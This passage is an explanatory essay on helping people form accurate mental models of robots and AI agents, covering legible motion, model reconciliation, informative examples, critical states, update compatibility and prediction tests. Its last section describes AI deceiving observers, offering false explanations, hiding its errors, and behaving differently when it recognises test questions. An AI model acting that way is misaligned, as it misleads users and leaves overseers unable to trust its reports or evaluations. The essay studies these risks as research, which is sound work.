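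Whether the curve is worthwhile depends on who is watching. It doesn't help a person who has just told the robot which cup to pick up. Another option is to teach people how the robot usually moves. If that took 7 points of their attention and worked just as well, it would be better than the curve for anyone who will watch more than ten movements, but not for a passer-by.

Dragan and Srinivasa's method starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to increase legibility. This often produces exaggerated motion, though they did not program the robot to exaggerate. But if the robot's goal is the middle of three objects in a row, the direct path is the most legible, because curving either way would suggest one of the others. To make the goal clearer, the method can also move the path closer to an obstacle than people expect, so a designer who cares about safety would need to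 limit how close the path can get.

### What observers made of the movements

To test whether the properties conflict in practice, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people on Mechanical Turk. They watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

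On average, people rated the direct paths as 0.8 points closer to what they had expected, but the results differed between the three characters. The direct path was clearly more predictable for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa say it was also more predictable for the human, but their adjusted p-value of 0.28 is not significant. For HERB, the curved path matched expectations at least as well as the direct one.

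A follow-up with five new people suggests why. They all imagined HERB's movement differently or for different reasons. One thought HERB's large hand would come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The formulas depend on what the observer thinks is efficient, and for an unfamiliar robot the designer may guess wrong.

The curved paths were more legible on average. They scored 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses and gave nothing for wrong ones, compared with 5.73 for the direct paths and 2.5 for random guessing (p = 0.019). But the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

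In a second study, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much exaggeration is useful by setting different limits on how inefficient the dot's path could be. They collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and guessed the goal. They were less confident and less often correct when the limit was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

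The two-goal formula cannot predict this confusion because it assumes that the robot must be heading for one of the goals. If an extreme swing adds 6 to the cost of reaching the true goal and 12 to the cost of reaching the other, the formula gives the true goal a probability of 99.8%. But an observer might start with a 5% suspicion that the robot is faulty, and think that a faulty robot is a tenth as likely to make any particular opening as a working robot is to make the most efficient one. After the extreme swing, that observer would give the true goal only 19% and a fault 81%. After the moderate curve in the table, they would still give the true goal 86%. Dragan and Srinivasa address this by capping the cost of the path, which keeps the robot within the range where people interpret its movements as the formula assumes.

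Researchers have since proposed other ways to generate legible movement. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), a comparison of ten methods found that one by Bodden and colleagues worked best. Legibility may also matter for training, because evaluators who misread a robot's goal may correct the wrong thing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that legible movement can lead people to give more informative feedback, but describes its effects on feedback quality as largely unexplored.

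A coding agent can also choose steps that distinguish its goal from others. Before changing a program, for example, it could write a new test that reproduces the reported fault. An agent whose only goal was to pass the existing tests would have little reason to do this. Like the curved path, the extra test takes time, but it is useful even if nobody is watching. It would be weaker evidence of the agent's goal if training rewarded writing such tests, because an agent might then write them whatever its goal was.

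### Correcting the person's model

If the behaviour has to stay as it is, the designer can look for the smallest correction to the person's beliefs that would make the behaviour seem sensible to them. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation. They represent a robot's model of a task as a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and each action, including what the action requires, what it does, and how much time or other resources it uses. The person's model is a similar list that may contain errors.

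For example, Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, so they expect the same plan without the tucking. The procedure is:

1. List the differences between the two models.
2. Apply one correction at a time to the person's model, and check whether the robot's plan is now the cheapest one that works.
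3. If no single correction is enough, try pairs, then larger sets.
4. Tell the person the first set that works.

Here, the person needs only one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. They do not need to hear that moving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically.

However, a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later find out that moving requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot needs a separate crouching action, and its plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, "moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it", avoids this because the plan then makes sense whichever of the remaining facts the person learns. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. It suits someone who will work with the robot for months, while the shorter one may be enough for a visitor.

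Explaining only what is necessary shortens some explanations much more than others. Chakraborti and colleagues created faulty versions of planning models by deleting parts at random. In problems about a planetary rover, one or two of the ten corrections were enough to justify the plan, but problems about deliveries required four or all five of the five corrections. Finding the shortest explanation can also be slow, because ten differences can form 1,024 sets. In problems about stacking blocks, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

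These tests involved no people, so they show what the method can compute but not whether anyone understands the explanations. The method also assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the person is as good at planning as the robot. There may also be several shortest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent under the theory.

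A correction that justifies one plan can leave a dangerous mistake in place. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a coding agent can't open the files that Git ignores. The agent's plan to repair a program makes sense to the user either way, so the smallest correction that justifies the plan is no correction, and the user's passwords in those files remain exposed. Designers should therefore also look for false beliefs that would lead people to do something harmful, even if those beliefs don't make the AI's current plan look strange.

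### Choosing examples that reveal an objective

People can also learn what to expect by watching an AI, but much of what they see may be uninformative. A self-driving car on an empty road behaves the same way whether it prioritises safety or speed. Watching it merge near another car reveals much more about its priorities. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing informative examples.

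The method represents the car's objective as a set of weights on features such as distance from other cars, acceleration and turning. It models how a person would update their beliefs about the weights after seeing the car drive in different situations. It then chooses up to ten situations to show, each time adding the one that most increases the probability of the correct weights.

The choice of examples depends on how the method assumes people learn. A perfect learner would rule out any set of weights for which the car's exact path was not the best possible. In this experiment, a single example would have taught such a learner the car's weights, because every other set would have produced a slightly different path. People cannot see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried assuming that people rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different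 path.

They tested the methods on 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, participants predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. Confidence earned them points when they were right and lost them points when they were wrong. The visible-difference method worked better than the one designed for a perfect learner (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked it for this comparison because it had performed best among several alternatives, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The visible-difference method did not do significantly better than showing eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

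People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Performance had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.03), but correlated strongly with a measure that penalised one-sided examples (0.83).

Huang and colleagues then ran a test with new participants, using examples that covered every driving strategy. When these examples were also chosen by the visible-difference method, they beat random examples, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Examples that covered every strategy but were otherwise random did not do significantly better than random ones (p = 0.159). The warning about one-sided examples is probably more useful than the particular method. A company that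 shows its coding agent deleting an outdated test should also show it keeping a sound one, or users may conclude that it deletes every test that fails.

### Showing the decisions that matter most

For deciding when to take control, a person may not need to know the AI's whole objective. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people what the AI does in critical states, where its choice of action matters a great deal. A state is critical if

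best Q-value − average Q-value > threshold,

where Q-values again measure the total reward to expect after each action.

In an invented example, the car ahead of a self-driving car brakes suddenly. The self-driving car assigns a Q-value of 10 to braking, −60 to swerving, −90 to keeping its speed and −100 to accelerating. The average is −60, so the gap between the best value and the average is 70. On an empty road, the values might be 10, 10, 9 and 9, which gives a gap of only 0.5. With a threshold of 20, the user would see the first situation but not the second.

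The Q-values are the AI's own estimates, so mistakes in them affect what the user sees. If the car has not learned that red lights matter, no red light will appear among its critical states, and the user has to notice that they are missing.

Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such mistakes. They split 72 people into six groups and showed them information about an AI that played the video game Pong. One group learned only that the AI won 95% of its games. The other groups saw critical states that the researchers had constructed to be correct or to contain one kind of mistake. When the AI took a wrong action in a critical state, people trusted it much less. When an important state was missing, their trust did not fall detectably. They tended to take control more often in critical situations, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

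Even among people who saw the AI handle the critical states correctly, almost half said they would take control in a similar situation. The groups had only about 12 people each, and the task was so simple that a missing example may not have seemed worrying. Huang and colleagues also report that, across their studies, seeing critical states led to more appropriate trust than just watching the AI act.

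People might notice omissions more easily if they wrote down the situations they cared about before seeing the AI's list. For a coding agent, a user might list deleting files, publishing changes and reading passwords. If the agent's list of critical states includes only the first two, the user can see that reading passwords is missing. The designer should also explain that the examples are not typical, because someone who sees ten difficult decisions, half of which go wrong, may otherwise conclude that the agent fails half the time.

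### When an improvement breaks expectations

An update can make an AI more accurate but its users less successful. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience of the system. In the earlier game with Marvin, accepting a correct recommendation paid 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button paid nothing. If an update made Marvin wrong in cases where players had learned to trust it, each error they accepted would cancel the earnings from four correct recommendations.

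Suppose again that Marvin is wrong only about small circles, which make up 15% of the objects, and that an update raises its accuracy to 90%. In an incompatible version of the update, Marvin becomes right about small circles but wrong about large squares, which make up 10% of the objects. In a compatible version, all the remaining errors are among the small circles. The table shows average earnings, in cents per round, for users who keep their old habits.

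| User's habit | Before the update | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Presses the button for small circles | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The incompatible update helps a user who knew nothing about Marvin's errors, but hurts one who had learned them perfectly. The second user now wastes time on small circles and wrongly trusts Marvin about large squares. They can earn 3.6 cents once they learn the new pattern, but each mistake they make while learning it costs them 16 cents. With a coding agent, such a mistake might cause a fault in a payment system.

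Bansal and colleagues found that the machine-learning methods of the time did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. They propose changing the training objective to penalise new errors. In a simplified form, the developer minimises

all errors + λ × new errors,

where new errors are those in cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra they count. Suppose one candidate makes 10 errors per 100 cases, all of them new, and another makes 12, none of them new. With λ at 0, the first candidate is better, with a score of 10 against 12. With λ at 0.5, it scores 15 and the second still scores 12.

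Compatibility can preserve a familiar weakness when a more accurate system is available. It also doesn't help new users, who have no habits from the earlier version. If an update is a large improvement, the developer may be better off accepting the new errors and warning existing users where they occur. That works only if the developer knows where the new errors are and users pay attention, so it makes sense to test whether users' predictions have changed before relying on the warning.

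### Testing whether explanations help people predict

A good explanation should help people predict what an AI will do in cases the explanation did not cover. Asking people whether they found it helpful is not enough to test this, because an explanation can raise their confidence without improving their predictions, as in the cooking-video study by Nourani and colleagues.

*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) finds that research on explanations has usually measured how well people make decisions, and seldom how their mental models develop. It proposes that explanations of an AI's reasoning should improve people's understanding of how the AI processes information, while feedback on results should improve their sense of when to rely on the AI or on themselves. The paper offers this as a theory for others to test.

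A researcher could test a coding agent's explanations by showing two groups the same examples of its work and giving only one group the explanations. Both groups would then predict what the agent will do on new tasks. These should include some where the explanation, if true, implies a particular action. For example, suppose the agent deletes a test and explains that the test checked a feature that no longer exists. The researcher could ask what the agent will do when a test of an existing feature fails. Someone who believes the explanation should expect the agent to repair the program and keep the test.

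The researcher then runs the agent on ten such tasks. Suppose people without the explanation give a 0.5 chance that it will delete the test in each task, and people with the explanation give 0.1. If the agent deletes none of the tests, the explanation improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.01. If it deletes six, the explanation worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.49, even though people may have found it clear. The researcher would not have discovered this by using only cases like the original one, because both groups would have expected the agent to delete another outdated test.

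The group without explanations should read something of similar length, such as further examples. A designer would naturally consider showing examples instead of explanations, because users will only read so much.

### Exploiting people's beliefs

The methods that help people understand an AI can also help to mislead them. In the example with two cups, the curved start of the robot's path makes the observer 88% confident that it is heading for one cup. A robot heading for the other cup could start the same way and then turn back. It would lose 4.5 + 8.2 = 12.7 points, compared with 10 for going straight there. If misleading the observer gained it more than 2.7 points, perhaps because the observer would otherwise get in its way, an efficient planner would choose the deceptive path. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, and the title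 of a 2019 paper by Losey and Sadigh, *Robots that take advantage of human trust*, describes a related possibility.

Explanations can be abused in the same way. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. They point out that without this restriction, a planner could produce false explanations that made its plan look good.

An agent can learn to deceive users without anyone intending it to. A coding agent that earns more reward when users leave it alone may learn to win their trust with easy jobs, like the cleanup before the major repair in the earlier example. An agent that earns more when its work looks good may learn to hide its errors, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls deceptive inflation. In both cases, training rewards the agent for the user's reaction, and creating a false belief is an easy way to get that reaction.

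Designers could instead judge a system by how accurate people's beliefs about it are after they use it. They would run a prediction test and prefer designs that lower the Brier score. By this standard, the deceptive path to the cup fails, and so does a clear explanation that leads people to expect the wrong action.

This standard is better than trust or satisfaction, but an average can hide rare events. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them sends a password to an outside company. A user who is certain that this never happens gets a Brier score of 0.001, and one who knows the exact rate gets 0.000999. The scores are nearly identical, but only the second user has a reason to move the passwords. Designers therefore need to test beliefs about serious events separately, or weight errors by the harm they would cause.

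The result also depends on which questions the designer asks. Users could have accurate beliefs about everything in the test and false beliefs about everything else. If developers used the score as a training reward, they could reward the AI for behaving differently when it recognised a test question. Keeping some questions secret and changing them often would make them harder to recognise. An AI that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the accuracy of users' beliefs can only be one requirement alongside usefulness.

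People can also learn to predict an AI by coming to think like it. Holstein and Satzger warn that if a decision-maker's mental models align with the AI over time, the person may rely on it too much and contribute less of their own. Someone who had adopted all of an AI's mistakes would predict its answers very well but catch none of its errors. To detect this, a researcher can ask users both what the AI will answer in each new case and what the right answer is. A user who predicts that the AI will call a faulty payment program safe, and who also calls it safe, has an accurate belief about the AI but has missed its mistake.
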